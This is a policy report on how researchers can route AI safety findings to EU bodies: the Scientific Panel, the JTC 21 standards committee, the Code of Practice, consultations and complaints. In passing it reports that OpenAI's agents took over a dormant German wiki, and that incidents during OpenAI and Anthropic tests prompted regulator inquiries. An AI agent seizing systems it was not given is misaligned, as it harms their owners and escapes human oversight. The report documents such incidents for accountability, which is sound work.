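It is hard to tell how much the Panel added. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported a request to both companies by 9 October, the day of the special meeting, and Uuk described a request for additional information in November. The Panel's questions may have gone mainly into the November request. Even so, they reached two frontier developers within seven weeks of the meeting, and the Forum has achieved nothing comparable.

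The AI Office sent the requests after finding OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected a decision on formal investigations in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

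The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so it may not cover them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A researcher who can reproduce similar behaviour in a released model would have especially useful evidence, because the exemption would be much harder to invoke.

This is a good time to approach the Panel, because a note is more likely to influence its plans while members are still choosing topics. On 23 November, the Panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office also invited members to suggest other topics.

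### Standards committees

JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, is the place to give input on how providers should test high-risk systems. An expert joins a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and pays its membership fee. The expert can then ask to join the national delegation and take part in JTC 21's working groups, which draft the texts. The national bodies vote on the drafts.

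The fee is probably the smallest obstacle. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described following the work and collecting her members' comments as a full-time job. But someone active in one national committee said at most five people actually write the standards, so a researcher who has time to draft could have a lot of influence.

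Companies can send more people. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, which together make up 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, so the group searched LinkedIn for "JTC21" and added people whom others had named in posts or conference profiles.

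The 55% is a rough estimate. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have accounted for 39% to 68% of them, depending on who the 57 unidentified experts were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that self-reporting was biased, but consultants have an obvious reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn. Corporations alone made up 38% of the people it found.

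The Commission has given two different answers about industry's share of the experts. In January 2025, it accepted that industry held the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who was looking into a complaint from the same group, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, and said it held no official statistics.

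Both answers could be right. The membership may have changed, or some of the "independents" may be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory had grouped with industry. The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter because the Commission gave no response rate for it. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

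Experts on JTC 21 have changed at least one important text. Large American companies wanted the EU to use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, and one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. JTC 21 decided to review the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also judged it unsuitable for the Act. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but CEN and CENELEC adopted a separate European standard in July 2026.

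An objection raised in JTC 21 also reaches the AI Office early. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were registered as observers there, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They advise on what the law requires and comment on the texts, but don't draft them.

A newcomer is now too late to help draft most of the first standards, which CEN and CENELEC want to finish by the end of 2026. But anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment during a public enquiry without becoming a member, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. Future standards may be easier to influence. The Commission proposed in October 2026 to let other standards organisations contribute and to cut the average time it takes to write a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels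 Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Joining a national committee now makes most sense for an organisation that expects to stay for several years.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice directly addresses how frontier developers handle systemic risk, but outsiders' main chance to shape it was during the drafting. Around 1,000 organisations and individuals responded to the AI Office's invitation to take part, and the Office approved nearly 400 organisations. They could comment on drafts and attend working groups and plenary meetings, while independent chairs, including Bengio, wrote the text.

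Participants had little chance to argue a point in person. They sent questions in advance through an online platform, voted on them, and usually heard answers to the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves. Deadlines were short, and some participants had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

Companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, alleges that this access helped large technology companies weaken the Code. The reported list of invited companies included fifteen American ones, nearly half the total. Sources said the other participants never received the promised minutes. Civil society got one dedicated workshop, after the third draft, where it heard that only minor changes were still possible.

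The best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers to member states, asking for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change, but the workshops may not have been the reason. The chairs could have reached the same view themselves, or member states could have pressed for it after reading the papers.

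The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the two groups when the groups published their claims, and no later answer to those specific claims appears to be public. Google had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the participants overall, but only the developers had the extra workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

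The AI Office does not appear to have opened a new drafting round, so outsiders have no regular way to propose changes to the Code now. They can still report incidents to the companies that signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must give users and other third parties a clear way to do this. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem.

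Relying on the company alone would be unwise. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, and the filing became public only in September. A researcher who finds something similar should send the AI Office a dated copy of whatever they send the company.

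### Consultations and direct submissions

Anyone can answer a public consultation, and a short response might take two or three days. The AI Office's current consultation, open until 15 January 2027, is on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, rather than build them, must complete this assessment before putting a system into use.

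The template is not closely related to frontier safety, but the organisations concerned will have to use the final version. Suppose a researcher has found that caseworkers stop checking a system's recommendations after a few weeks. The researcher could propose a question about how often the organisation will test whether its staff still catch errors. Such a comment works best if it quotes the relevant part of the draft, summarises the evidence in a few lines and includes replacement wording.

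The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) is a good example of a targeted response. The draft sets out how the Commission will run enforcement cases about AI systems. The institute broadly supported it but asked for equal treatment on time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters to researchers because a company under investigation may see the evidence against it and work out who supplied it. The institute published its comments on 19 November, and it is too early to know whether they will change the text.

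Stakeholders can send submissions directly to the AI Office at any time, but it has no general duty to answer them. It also has limited staff, with 40 of its 140 employees working on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A long report with no clear request could easily go unread. It is better to state the model, the result and the action wanted on the first page, and to offer the data separately.

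Open letters take even fewer resources, but their effect is hard to trace. In a November letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. If the Commission opens formal investigations, the letter might have helped, but the Commission was already collecting the companies' answers when the letter came out.

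Unlike a letter, a formal complaint can put the AI Office under a deadline. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a national market surveillance authority. If that authority then asks the AI Office to investigate, the AI Office must respond within four months. The authority doesn't have to pass the complaint on, so a complaint is worth trying mainly when the researcher can point to a specific rule that a company seems to have broken.

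### Where to send a finding first

The best route depends mostly on what kind of evidence the researcher has. A result that could help someone carry out an attack should not go into a public consultation, because the Commission often publishes the responses. It is safer to send a Panel member a summary without the dangerous details and agree on how to share the rest. The Forum may be a useful second route, especially for work on agents if the AI Office asks for advice on them.

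| Evidence | Best first route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous-capability result | A member of the Scientific Panel | The Panel can alert the AI Office and is already planning work on the most serious risks. |
| A test method | JTC 21 for high-risk systems, or the Scientific Panel for general-purpose models | JTC 21 writes the standards for high-risk systems, and the Panel helps to develop evaluations of general-purpose models. |
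| A drafting flaw | The public consultation on that text | Officials can still change the wording, and anyone can respond. |
| A problem seen in deployment | The provider's incident channel, with a copy to the AI Office | A signatory of the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, and the copy shows when the company knew. |
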